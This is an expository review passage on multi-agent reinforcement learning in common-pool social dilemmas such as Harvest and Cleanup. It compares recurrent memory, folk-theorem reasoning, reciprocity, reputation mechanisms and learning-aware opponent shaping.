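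*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) later found a smaller benefit from the influence reward. All its agents had a GRU and saw a window of 15 by 15 cells. In Cleanup, agents that learned with PPO from their own rewards did worst. Agents with the influence reward did only marginally better than these, and no better than agents rewarded for curiosity. But the agents trained for at most a million steps, while Jaques and colleagues sometimes phased in the influence reward over hundreds of millions, so the influence agents may not have had enough time.

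None of these studies had a memoryless group, so they can't show whether the baseline agents would have done even worse without their LSTMs. The same is true of the first Melting Pot paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), whose baseline agents all used LSTMs of the same size. Guo and colleagues don't compare agents with and without recurrence either, but they do show how much the reward matters. In their Clean Up, agents with an 11-by-11 window earned nothing when each was rewarded for its own apples, and 970 when all shared a common reward.

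### The same learner with and without a GRU

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) ran the most direct test on both games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They trained their agents with and without a GRU under a partial view, though their main aim was to make agents consider one another's welfare without seeing one another's rewards.

Their learner for which the figures are clearest is SRA-EI, short for self-referenced advantage with empathetic influence. (Despite the name, it does not use the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues.) During training, each agent proceeds as follows:

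1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. It applies this model to the other agents' views and actions, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.
3. It scores how much better or worse things went for each of the others than it would have expected in that position.
4. It adds the others' average score, multiplied by a weight α, to the score for its own action. A high total makes the action more likely in future, and a low total makes it less likely.

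An agent that strips a patch of apples loses some of the credit for eating them if the other agents' prospects get worse. Each agent receives the others' views and actions only for training, and during play it acts only on its own view.

SRA-EI agents already have a reason to leave apples unpicked and clean the river, because their training gives weight to how the other agents fare. Adding the GRU therefore tests whether memory helps them do this, not whether it would make self-interested agents cooperate.

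Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest seven, each with a window of 15 by 15 cells. In the recurrent version, both the policy and the critic, the part that estimates future reward, had a GRU. The training chain reached back 64 steps. The researchers trained each version for 7 million steps and reported averages over eight new runs. The table also gives results for memoryless agents that could see the whole map:

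| Game and learner | Full view, no memory | Partial view, no memory | Partial view, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, SRA-EI | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Clean Up, same preference, given the others' true rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Commons Harvest, SRA-EI | 416 | 646 | 482 |

In Clean Up, the GRU raised the return of SRA-EI agents by about 35% and of agents given true rewards by about 16%. An inequity-averse learner that had earned nothing under the partial view earned about 400 with a GRU. Recurrent SRA-EI agents had the highest Nash welfare of any learner, 224. This measure is a geometric mean, so it equals the average return if all agents earn the same and drops towards zero if any agent gets nothing. Their average return was 345, so they still shared the apples unevenly. Among the agents given true rewards, the poorest earned nothing with or without a GRU.

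In Commons Harvest, the GRU lowered SRA-EI's return by about 25%. To test whether the recurrent agents needed longer to learn, Mohamed and colleagues reran them for 14 million steps. SRA-EI barely changed after the first 7 million, so the extra training did not close the gap. They conclude that training time isn't the problem. That seems right for SRA-EI, but the agents given the others' true rewards kept improving, so training time was at least part of the problem for them.

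### How far to trust the comparison

The results don't allow a fair comparison of self-interested agents with and without memory, which would be the most useful comparison for judging memory on its own. Plain PPO with a GRU earned only 3 apples in Clean Up. Mohamed and colleagues treat this as a tuning failure, because they chose each learner's settings from only two training runs and the settings for this one failed on the eight new runs. For Commons Harvest, they report 187 for plain PPO under the partial view but don't say whether the agents had a GRU.

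The two-run tuning also affects the SRA-EI results. The researchers tuned the feed-forward and recurrent versions of each learner separately, trying the social weight at one third, one and three times its full-view value, with two learning rates and two exploration settings. The comparison is therefore between the best settings they happened to find for each version, and some of the difference may come from the settings. The GRU also received the agent's previous action and reward as inputs, so it had extra information as well as a memory.

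The recurrent agents' lower score in Harvest does not necessarily mean that they harvested fewer apples. Mohamed and colleagues describe the results as apples produced, but their measure is collective return, which fines reduce. Each hit with the beam lowers the collective return by 51 points, so slightly more than three extra hits per episode could explain the whole difference between 646 and 482, even if the recurrent agents harvested just as many apples. In the longer runs, the recurrent inequity-averse learner did collapse into beam fights at one of its settings.

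Recurrent networks can also be harder to train, even where memory ought to be useful. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) reports an ablation in Agar.io, a game where agents collect pellets and see only part of the map. The ablation added a GRU to PPO and retuned all the settings. The recurrent agents did well in a simple version of the task, but overall the GRU improved results little and sometimes made them worse.

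A financial game with a known solution supports the same conclusion. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), PPO agents could see everything relevant, so they needed no memory. In the simpler version of the game, a feed-forward agent came close to the solution, while an LSTM agent remained inaccurate. The researchers then trained the networks directly on the correct actions instead of by trial and error. The feed-forward network again stayed close to the solution when it played the game, but the LSTM's results varied considerably between runs.

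Training the network on 64-step stretches may also handicap it in Harvest, where a spot with only one apple nearby can take 200 steps or more to regrow. Such short stretches give the network little direct training in remembering a thin patch for that long.

### Is the hidden river the reason?

One hypothesis for why the same kind of memory would help in Clean Up but not in Harvest is that more useful information is out of the agent's view in Clean Up. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) treats the distance between the waste and the apples as part of the dilemma. Because of that distance, an agent in the orchard may see little or none of the river, so its current view may not show whether it should go and clean. A memory of the river could help it decide, especially as waste builds up at a fairly predictable rate.

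In Harvest, by contrast, the single-agent control by Perolat and colleagues suggested that an agent doesn't need memory to recognize the last apple in a patch. Memory could still help it choose which patch to visit next, but with seven agents on the map, its memory of a distant patch may soon be out of date.

The full-view results don't fit this hypothesis well. If agents did worse because they couldn't see the river, memoryless agents should earn more when they can see the whole map. Without memory, SRA-EI earned almost the same either way, 1,286 with the full view and about 1,280 without it. With a GRU and a partial view, it earned more than memoryless agents that could see everything. This comparison isn't decisive, because the full-view agents trained for 5 million steps instead of 7 million and were tuned differently, but it suggests that the GRU did more than fill in the hidden parts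 of the map.

Recurrent memory may have given agents information that no single view shows, such as how fast apples are growing. It may also have helped agents keep to a role. Xiang and colleagues found that groups did well in Clean Up when some agents specialized in cleaning and others in eating, and became good at their part. A GRU that receives the agent's last action and reward could help an agent that has started cleaning to continue, whereas a feed-forward agent would have to choose each action from its current view alone.

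Adding a GRU to agents that can see the whole map could separate these explanations. If the GRU helps because the river is hidden, most of its benefit should disappear. Mohamed and colleagues used recurrent agents only with a partial view of the map.

Neither result provides much evidence about remembering individuals. In both games, all the other agents looked the same to an agent, so it could not recognize one that had left its field of view and come back.

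### One forager and ten

An ablation outside Harvest and Cleanup shows more clearly how memory can help a single agent and what happens to that benefit in a group. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) studies agents that must eat from a shared stock to stay alive. There is no map. The stock starts at 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step. An agent can take up to 5 units per step and needs 2 to survive. It stores the rest as energy, and its reward rises with the amount stored.

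The initial stock for one agent grows by 2.5 units per step. The agent can live on it indefinitely by taking only the 2 units it needs per step, but taking 5 per step empties the stock after about 139 steps. Below 400 units, the stock grows by less than the agent needs, but an agent with stored energy can still let it recover by not eating for a while.

Payne and colleagues studied agents that had to learn within a single life, rather than over thousands of episodes as agents can in Harvest and Cleanup. They tested a form of Q-learning and an evolutionary method in which each agent keeps 30 small networks and repeatedly replaces the worst. At each step, an agent chose how low to let its energy fall before eating again, and the highest setting amounted to eating all the time.

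Agents without memory already saw the current size of the stock, how many agents were alive and how many were collecting. To add memory, the researchers replaced the first layer of the network with an LSTM that received the last 25 observations. This mainly added information about trends. For example, an agent could now tell that a stock of 450 units had recently been 500.

When a single agent had the stock to itself, recurrent memory (an LSTM) made a large difference over 30 runs. Most agents without an LSTM soon learned to eat constantly, used up the stock and died. LSTM agents trained with the evolutionary method also ate greedily at first, but they cut back as the stock fell and often settled at a level it could support. With Q-learning, the LSTM agents harvested moderately in most runs.

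Survival alone is weak evidence of foresight in this game. In an earlier test with only two choices, 16% of the memoryless Q-learning agents survived all 1,000 steps because they had failed to learn that greed brought more reward. An LSTM could produce survivors the same way if it merely slowed learning. But slow learning can't easily explain agents that first learned to be greedy and then stopped being greedy as the stock ran down.

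The benefit of memory may also depend on the agent having only one life in which to learn. In previous work on the same problem, a single agent without an LSTM learned to harvest moderately after dying in a few episodes, and continued to do so. Lone agents therefore seem able to learn restraint without memory, but memory seems to let them learn it without first ruining the resource several times.

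The researchers then put ten agents on one stock ten times as large, so each agent's share was unchanged. Without an LSTM, none of the agents survived. Agents with an LSTM ate less as the stock shrank and lived longer, but most still died. Under the evolutionary method, agents lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. Payne and colleagues conclude that memory did not overcome the social dilemma, because an agent that kept taking more could still earn more than those that held back.

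The arithmetic shows that one agent's restraint achieves little in a group of ten. If all ten take 5 units per step, the stock lasts about 139 steps. If one notices the decline at once and takes only 2 while the others keep taking 5, it lasts about 152. If an agent harvesting alone made the same change, its stock would never run out.

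## Remembering what others did

In Payne and colleagues' group of ten, one forager's restraint would have made more difference if the other nine had responded to it. If agents stop holding back once one of them strips a patch, taking more apples now leaves that agent with fewer later. Memory can change an agent's incentive to overharvest in this way, but the other agents must be the ones that remember.

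### The folk theorem

Game theorists study this effect in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice round after round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the central result, which applies when the game never ends and the players care enough about the future. Any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it can then be a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

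The simplest strategy of this kind, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to Friedman, is to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation earns 3 per round, while a defector earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ),

which is true when the discount factor γ is at least one third.

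Besides patience, cooperation requires that the other players detect a defection and that their threat to respond be credible. A threat is not credible if carrying it out would leave the punishers worse off than ignoring the defection. The threat in Friedman's strategy is credible because defecting is the best reply when everyone else defects. Harsher punishments may be credible only if players also punish anyone who fails to punish.

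The game must also have no known last round. If it has one, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so everyone defects. Players then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A recurrent Harvest agent might learn to count the steps to the end of an episode, so memory could make overharvesting worse near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long but finite game can still support cooperation if players think there is a small chance that another player is "irrational" in the right way.

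Harvest differs from a repeated game in a more serious way, because eating in one round changes what is left for the next. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extends the theorem to games whose state changes, provided that no single player can stop the game from reaching any of its states again. One Harvest agent can violate this condition by eating the last apple in a patch, at least until the map resets. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out that restraint can be an equilibrium in Harvest. Cleanup comes closer to meeting the condition, because a polluted river can recover.

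Their proof also requires public signals that distinguish one player's deviation from another's, but a stripped patch does not show who stripped it.

### How many patches does restraint need?

To illustrate the size of the incentive, suppose n agents share k of the four-cell patches used earlier, each with three apples standing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the regrowth from one patch is worth 5 apples now, so if all the agents hold back and share equally, each gets 5k/n.

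Now suppose one agent strips a patch and gets 3. The others see this at once, and everyone strips the remaining patches in equal shares, which adds 3(k − 1)/n. Restraint is worth at least as much if

5k/n ≥ 3 + 3(k − 1)/n, or k ≥ 1.5(n − 1).

Two agents need 2 patches, five need 6, and seven need 9. The other patches act as a deposit, and an agent that cheats loses its share. A larger group needs more of these patches because each agent's share is smaller.

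The condition becomes much stricter if the thief is fast or the others are slow to notice. If an agent can strip m patches before anyone responds, the group needs at least 1.5m(n − 1) patches. If it strips one patch and the others notice only with probability p, and otherwise carry on as before, the group needs at least 1 + (3n − 5)/(2p). The table rounds up to whole patches:

| Agents | Immediate response | Two patches stripped before the response | Theft noticed half the time | Immediate response, discount factor 0.995 |
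|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 3 |

An agent that could strip every patch before anyone responded would get 3k, which is more than 5k/n in any group. More patches would not help against such an agent, or if agents were very impatient. At a discount factor of 0.98, the regrowth from three standing apples is worth 2.5, less than the apples themselves.

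The illustration leaves out walking time, which slows the thief, and the limited observation window, which delays detection. In the real game, an agent may find a stripped patch long after the thief has left.

Even when the condition holds, mutual overharvesting remains an equilibrium. If everyone else is stripping patches, an agent that leaves apples standing only leaves more for the others, so it strips too, and each gets 3k/n instead of 5k/n. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* finds a similar range of outcomes in a standard model of a renewable resource. The players' strategies depend only on the current state, and there are infinitely many equilibria. All of them eventually lead to overuse, though some first keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. Harvesting at the maximum rate is also an equilibrium if there are enough players.

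Memory makes the better outcome possible, but independent learners may still never find it.

### Judging others by one's own harvest

The illustration assumed that agents could see a theft. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed a strategy for two players who can't see each other's actions. An agent keeps a running average of its own reward. It cooperates while the average is above a threshold and defects while it is below:

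T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward per step when it cooperates with a defector, and α sets how lenient it is. If ρ_CC were 2, ρ_CD were 1 and α were 0.2, the agent would cooperate as long as it averaged more than 1.8 per step.

This strategy therefore adds only one number to the agent's memory. Peysakhovich and Lerer program the rule for when to switch, so the agent doesn't learn it. They train a cooperative policy on the two players' combined reward and a selfish policy on the agent's own reward, then set the threshold by simulating games between these policies.

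They tested the strategy in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so both agents do best if each leaves the young fish for the other. Neither can see what happens across the lake. Agents with the reward threshold kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. A partner that had defected could regain cooperation by letting the agent's average reward recover.

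The strategy is weaker when losses come rarely or late. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so both players do best by never scoring. Against an agent with the threshold, a partner gained 3.3 points by cooperating instead of defecting. The researchers then replaced the certain loss of 2 with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The average loss was the same, but the partner now did 5.7 points worse by cooperating. In games of 1,000 steps, the agent often took too long to find out that its partner was defecting. Against a strategy that needs more computation, because it estimates the expected effect of each action instead of waiting for the result, the partner still did 2.5 points better by cooperating.

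Losses in Harvest also arrive late. The strategy's long-run guarantees require average reward to settle eventually at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state, and Harvest doesn't meet that condition. After a patch dies, an agent's income may stay below the threshold even if everyone has started holding back again. The agent would then keep defecting in response to damage that nobody could repair.

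With more than two players, a low income has another ambiguity, because it doesn't show which of the others caused it.

### One innovator and four imitators

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, brought conditional cooperation to Harvest and Cleanup with groups of five. One agent, the innovator, learned only from the ordinary reward of the game. The other four, the imitators, also had a built-in urge to match how well the innovator treated others. Each imitator received an extra reward of

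−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N scores an agent's recent "niceness". The extra reward is highest, at zero, when the scores are equal, so an imitator loses by being nicer than the innovator as well as by being less nice. The researchers also scaled this term to control its weight against the apples.

They tried two measures of niceness, one of which they wrote themselves. Under that measure, a Cleanup agent scored a point whenever it removed waste. A Harvest agent scored between 0 and 3 for each apple it ate, depending on how many other apples were within distance 2, so eating the last apple in a patch scored 0.

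In the other version, each imitator learned the measure with a niceness network. The network makes two estimates of the imitator's own future reward, one from the innovator's situation and one from that situation together with the innovator's action. The niceness of an action is the difference:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the estimate before taking the action into account and Q the estimate after. If an imitator could expect 10 more apples, for example, but only 9 once the innovator had eaten the last apple in a patch, that action would score −1. The imitator then uses the same network to score its own actions, which makes sense only if both agents have the same options and payoffs.

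Eccles and colleagues checked the network's scores in Coins, a two-player game where taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. The network scored such actions −0.35 on average, and scored taking one's own coins or no coin very close to zero.

Older actions count for less. In Cleanup, an action loses 5% of its weight per step, so it keeps about 36% after 20 steps and less than 1% after 100. Because the memory is short, imitators forgive quickly, but an innovator could also strip a patch and have a nearly clean record soon afterwards.

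In Harvest, a group of selfish agents scored only 0.1 on sustainability, which Eccles and colleagues express as a fraction of the episode. Steady harvesting would score 0.5. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples early in training, but their sustainability and collective return then recovered. The hand-written measure worked faster and better than the niceness network, probably because the imitators didn't have to learn what good conduct was. Even after training, the group with niceness networks came fairly close to ruining the patches.

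In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator cleaned far more and earned a far higher collective return than selfish agents did. The innovator went to the river from time to time, and several imitators followed it. To measure who influenced whom, the researchers trained another network to predict the agents' actions and recorded the strength of its links between them. With the hand-written measure, the link from innovator to imitator was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction and 0.27 between selfish agents. With niceness networks, the link from innovator to imitator was only 0.35.

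### Memory or the urge to imitate?

The innovator learned to clean, without any direct reward for cleaning, because the imitators' behaviour depended on its own, as the folk theorem would suggest. It did not need to model how the imitators learned, because they responded to its behaviour within the episode.

The imitators responded to defectors because Eccles and colleagues rewarded them for imitating, whereas the folk theorem requires players to have their own reasons for responding. All the agents had an LSTM of the same size, so the selfish groups also had a memory, yet they still overharvested. Cleaning and collective return fell quickly when the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning.

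The imitators needed some information about the innovator's recent conduct. Their LSTM could store this information, and some of it would be visible in the current view. Eccles and colleagues didn't train imitators without an LSTM, so the experiment can't show how much the memory contributed. But it does show that responding during the episode matters. In Cleanup, imitators that only copied the innovator's general policy, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents. This kind of copying takes many episodes, so the innovator doesn't see others respond to what it has just done.

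The imitators also never had to decide whom to follow, because the researchers gave each group only one innovator. If all five agents had been free to choose, some might have cleaned while others stayed in the orchard, and an agent that responded to one of them would have affected them all.

### Why withdrawing restraint punishes everyone

Two people can keep cooperation going by reciprocating, but in groups of three or more it declines over time. According to *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, this is because an agent that stops cooperating in a common pool hurts everyone, while in a two-player game it hurts only its partner.

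*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* illustrates the difficulty with a public goods game. Four people can each put €1 into an account. The money doubles, and all four share it equally. If three contribute, each of them gains €0.50 and the free-rider gains €1.50. If one contributor then withdraws in protest, the free-rider's gain falls by €0.50, to €1, but the two remaining contributors also lose €0.50 each and gain nothing. The protester's gain rises to €1, so to an observer the protest looks just like free-riding.

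The same happens in the Harvest illustration. With five agents and ten patches, restraint is worth 10 to each agent. If one agent strips a patch and everyone then strips the rest, the thief ends up with 8.4 and the others with 5.4 each. If all five instead hold back after the theft, the thief gets 12 and the others get 9 each. The threat to strip the rest works because it takes 3.6 from the thief, but carrying it out also takes 3.6 from each of the other four. Once the theft has happened, all five would be better off if they agreed to forget it, but if agents expect to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters them.

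Wrongly concluding that another agent has overharvested can do as much damage as actual overharvesting. If one agent makes this mistake and starts stripping patches in response, the others may treat that as a new offence.

A separate way to reward or punish individuals avoids this problem. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had people play a public goods game in groups of 39 on average. After each round, every participant also played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two neighbours, where they could punish a low contributor without reducing the common fund. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more in later rounds if both neighbours had defected against them.

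The beams in Harvest and Cleanup can serve the same purpose, since they hit a chosen target. But to aim them at the right agents, the group needs to know who did what.

### When agents can tell who is who

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this knowledge in Cleanup. They studied 120 people, in groups of five, and 120 trained agents for each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had its own colour and the game displayed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked the same, and people could see only their own contribution.

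Human groups cleaned and earned significantly more when they could identify one another. They mostly organized the work by taking turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories. Groups that took turns more did better.

The agents showed the same pattern, but the researchers had given them a motive that they did not have to give people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues made agents lose reward when their cleaning differed from the group average. The penalty for cleaning less than average was about fifteen times as large, per unit, as the penalty for cleaning more. Agents in both conditions had an LSTM, but in the anonymous condition the researchers scrambled the record of contributions, and the LSTM could not make up for that. The motive also depended on this record, so scrambling it may have weakened the agents' reason to clean as well as their knowledge of who had cleaned.

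The human result is stronger evidence that a record of conduct can change behaviour, because the people brought their own motives to the game. But it doesn't show that they cleaned to avoid retaliation. They may have wanted others to think well of them, or the display may have made it easier to see whose turn it was.

### Gossip and its price

Colours and a public scoreboard give everyone the same record. In Harvest, an agent would have to hear from others about anything outside its window. *Gossip Agents* tests this with ten agents that share opinions of one another. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and updates it when it sees certain behaviour:

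- Eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view counts against an agent, and standing next to such an apple without eating it counts in its favour.
- If the observer sees no apples at all, this counts against every agent in view.
- Firing the time-out beam at an agent in good standing counts against the shooter. Firing at one with a bad reputation does not.

Agents within a set distance then average their opinions. The researchers compared distances of zero (which keeps opinions private), five cells, and the whole map. An agent sees another agent in yellow if its opinion of that agent is neutral or good, and in red if that opinion is bad. The agents' own networks are feed-forward and keep no memory between steps, so the software stores the entire record and shows them the resulting colors.

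Reputation had a large effect across ten training runs. Agents without it earned up to 67 apples each early in training, but only about 50 by the end, as they learned to deplete the patches. Agents with reputation earned more than 110 at all three sharing distances. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260 without reputation, but stayed well above that in groups with it, especially when agents shared opinions over longer distances.

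The larger harvest came from what looks like restraint, not from removing competitors as it had in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. Agents in the groups with reputation spent less time knocked out by the beam than agents without it, so more of them were on the map, yet they left more apples to regrow.

The reason for the restraint is less clear, because an agent's reward at each step was its apples plus its reputation score, an average of the others' recent opinions of it. An agent that kept a score of just 0.2 for 1,000 steps would earn 200 points from it, more than it earned from apples. Since the rules for a good reputation include leaving the last apples alone, the training rewarded restraint directly, and agents didn't have to discover that a bad reputation would leave them with fewer apples later.

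Showing agents the red and yellow colours without rewarding them for their reputation would separate the effect of seeing the colours from the effect of the reward. Comparing sharing distances doesn't separate them, because the software averages all the opinions to calculate the reward even when they stay private.

Wider sharing helped agents aim the beam at those with bad reputations instead of punishing everyone for one agent's behaviour. But when agents shared opinions across the whole map, incomes became less equal. *Gossip Agents* suggests that an agent with a bad reputation then faced repeated time-outs from everyone and had little chance to recover. Sharing within five cells kept most of the gain in sustainability without making incomes less equal.

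An agent may also get a bad reputation it doesn't deserve. Under the rule about bare ground, an agent loses standing if others see it in an empty area, even if it arrived after the apples were gone. These agents always report their opinions truthfully, but a self-interested agent might gain by spreading a false opinion of a rival, because the others would then feel free to knock the rival out.

Fixed rules of this kind require a designer who already knows what good conduct looks like. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) removes that requirement with COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to judge one another while they learn how to act. They get no extra reward for a good reputation, so it can matter only through how others treat them. This is much closer to the mechanism in the folk theorem. However, the agents play two-player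 games, where refusing to cooperate affects only the partner. In a shared orchard, a single choice affects several others at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, address that situation by having individuals judge the reputation of the whole group. An agent could then hold back in a group with a good reputation and stop holding back in one with a bad reputation, but the worst member of the group could still take the apples it spared.

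## Histories long enough to show others learning

An agent that always cleans the river in Cleanup gives the others a reason to learn never to clean. An independent learner cannot discover this, because its training credits each action only with reward that arrives before the episode ends, while the others change their policies between episodes. If it refused to clean alone for fifty episodes, the others would find few apples, and their training might eventually lead one of them to clean. But the first agent's training would reflect only the apples it lost by refusing, so it would probably return to cleaning long before then.

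To discover the connection, an agent needs a history that spans many episodes and training that gives it credit for rewards in later episodes. Opponent shaping is the attempt to influence what another agent learns. It differs from the threats behind the folk theorem, which work through strategies that players already have.

### Credit that crosses the reset

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, gave agents both the long history and the later credit. Their method, COALA-PG, pairs a learning-aware agent with a naive learner, which is their name for an independent learner that updates its weights frequently. Training goes as follows:

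1. The two agents play B copies of the game in parallel, each for T steps.
2. The games reset, and the naive learner updates its weights using all B games. The learning-aware agent keeps its weights as they are, but its memory of each game carries over.
3. They repeat this for M episodes, so each history covers M × T steps and shows the partner changing.
4. Only then does the learning-aware agent update its own weights.

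Its objective is the total reward over the whole sequence, averaged over the parallel games:

J = E[ (1/B) Σ_b Σ_l r(b, l) ],

where b runs over the games and l over all M × T steps. The partner's weights are a hidden part of the environment. As long as the partner learns by a fixed rule, its changes follow a pattern, much as apple regrowth does, and the agent can learn to affect both.

The estimator for improving this objective has the standard form of policy-gradient training, which makes an action a more likely after a history h if its credit is high:

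∇J = E[ Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a | h) × credit(b, l) ].

The difference lies in the credit:

credit(b, l) = (1/B) × (reward still to come in this episode of game b + reward in all later episodes of all B games).

Later rewards from every game count because the naive learner pools its experience across games. One action changes the naive learner's update only slightly, but the updated learner then plays in all B games.

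For example, suppose an agent plays 16 games in parallel and refuses to clean in one of them. It loses one apple now, but the refusal changes its partner's training so that the agent later earns 0.1 more apples in each game. The credit for refusing is (−1 + 1.6)/16, or about +0.04, so training makes refusal more likely. A learner that counted only its rewards from the game in which it refused would get −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and learn to stop refusing. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, averages the later rewards over all the games but does not average the current reward, so it also gets −0.9.

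Meulemans and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average, and it doesn't require access to the partner's weights or learning rule. Their policy used Hawk, a recurrent network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. The naive learners used the same kind of network but with only the current episode as input.

### Extortion as a route to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues use a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why influence over a partner's learning would lead to cooperation and not just to exploitation. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

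An agent can extort its partner by cooperating four times out of five after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average in the next round, so a naive learner should learn to cooperate all the time. It then earns 0.6 per round, while the extorting agent earns 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from full mutual cooperation. This counts as extortion because the partner does better by cooperating than by defecting, but gets the smaller share of the gain. Against naive learners, learning-aware agents developed policies close to a family of such strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

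When two extorters meet, neither changes its weights during the sequence, so neither can quickly train the other to submit. Each can only adapt to the other's existing policy, which returns 1.6 units of reward for every unit an agent gives up by cooperating. If both cooperate only four times out of five in reply, cooperation fades, so each would gain by cooperating more often. In the experiments, two learning-aware agents that had first learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

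Cooperation also depended on which agents trained together. Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when their groups included naive learners, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Even an agent that always defects can profit by rewarding naive learners for cooperating, so it has a reason to change. The other learning-aware agents then make extortion less profitable than cooperation. Without naive learners, no agent sees another one learning, so the history contains no evidence that defecting now leads others to defect later.

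Meulemans and colleagues calculated these results exactly for simple policies, then repeated the experiment with Hawk networks that learned by trial and error over sequences of 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. Three quarters of the partners were naive learners, and the agents had to work out from the history which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG again extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. Agents with the same network and long history but M-FOS's credit rule ended in mutual defection. A version of COALA-PG that ignored the parallel games also failed. But when COALA-PG agents trained with both M-FOS agents and naive learners, the COALA-PG and M-FOS agents did almost equally well against each other, with one kind earning 0.850 per round and the other 0.853, not far below the 1 earned by full cooperation.

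LOLA, a shaping method from 2018, fits the same explanation. A LOLA agent doesn't need a long history because it uses the other agents' weights to calculate how those agents would change over the next few updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead. When they looked 20 updates ahead, they earned little because each tried to extort the other.

### Cleanup with two players

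CleanUp-lite is a much smaller version of Cleanup, with two players on a grid of 5 by 4 cells. One edge column is the river, and the opposite one is the orchard. A new patch of dirt appears with probability 0.35 per step, and an agent cleans a patch by walking onto it. A new apple appears with probability 2/3 if one cell is dirty, 1/3 if two are, and 0 if three or more are. The game starts with three dirty cells, so no apple can grow until someone cleans. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps. Each episode lasts 64 steps, and both agents see the whole grid.

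Meulemans and colleagues first trained agents with naive partners only, in sequences of 100 episodes (6,400 steps). COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with M-FOS or with the version that ignored parallel games. The naive partners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents, and zapped them less often than they zapped agents trained with the other methods. The COALA-PG agents exploited their partners, but the partners also earned more with them than with the other agents, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew.

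In the second experiment, three quarters of the partners were naive and the rest were learning-aware. Pairs of COALA-PG agents again earned more than pairs trained by the other methods. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. The paper plots the returns, averaged over five training runs, but gives no numerical values, so it is hard to say how large the gain was.

The second experiment used sequences of only five episodes. A naive learner starting from scratch would barely have improved in that time, so the researchers made each one a copy of a learning-aware agent at the start. The histories so produced showed skilled agents adjusting their behaviour rather than beginners learning the game.

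### Learning within a single game

A history may not need to span several episodes if the partner learns within one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the division into naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents had an ordinary GRU and played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as above. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player, whose five random probabilities set how likely it was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

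An agent does well against such varied partners only if it works out during the game what its partner is like and adapts. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so this learning happens in its recurrent state. Researchers call it in-context learning.

The agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods tested. One was A2C, a standard method in the same family as A3C. The other was a new method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the course of a game and the agent uses those predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and compare its options.

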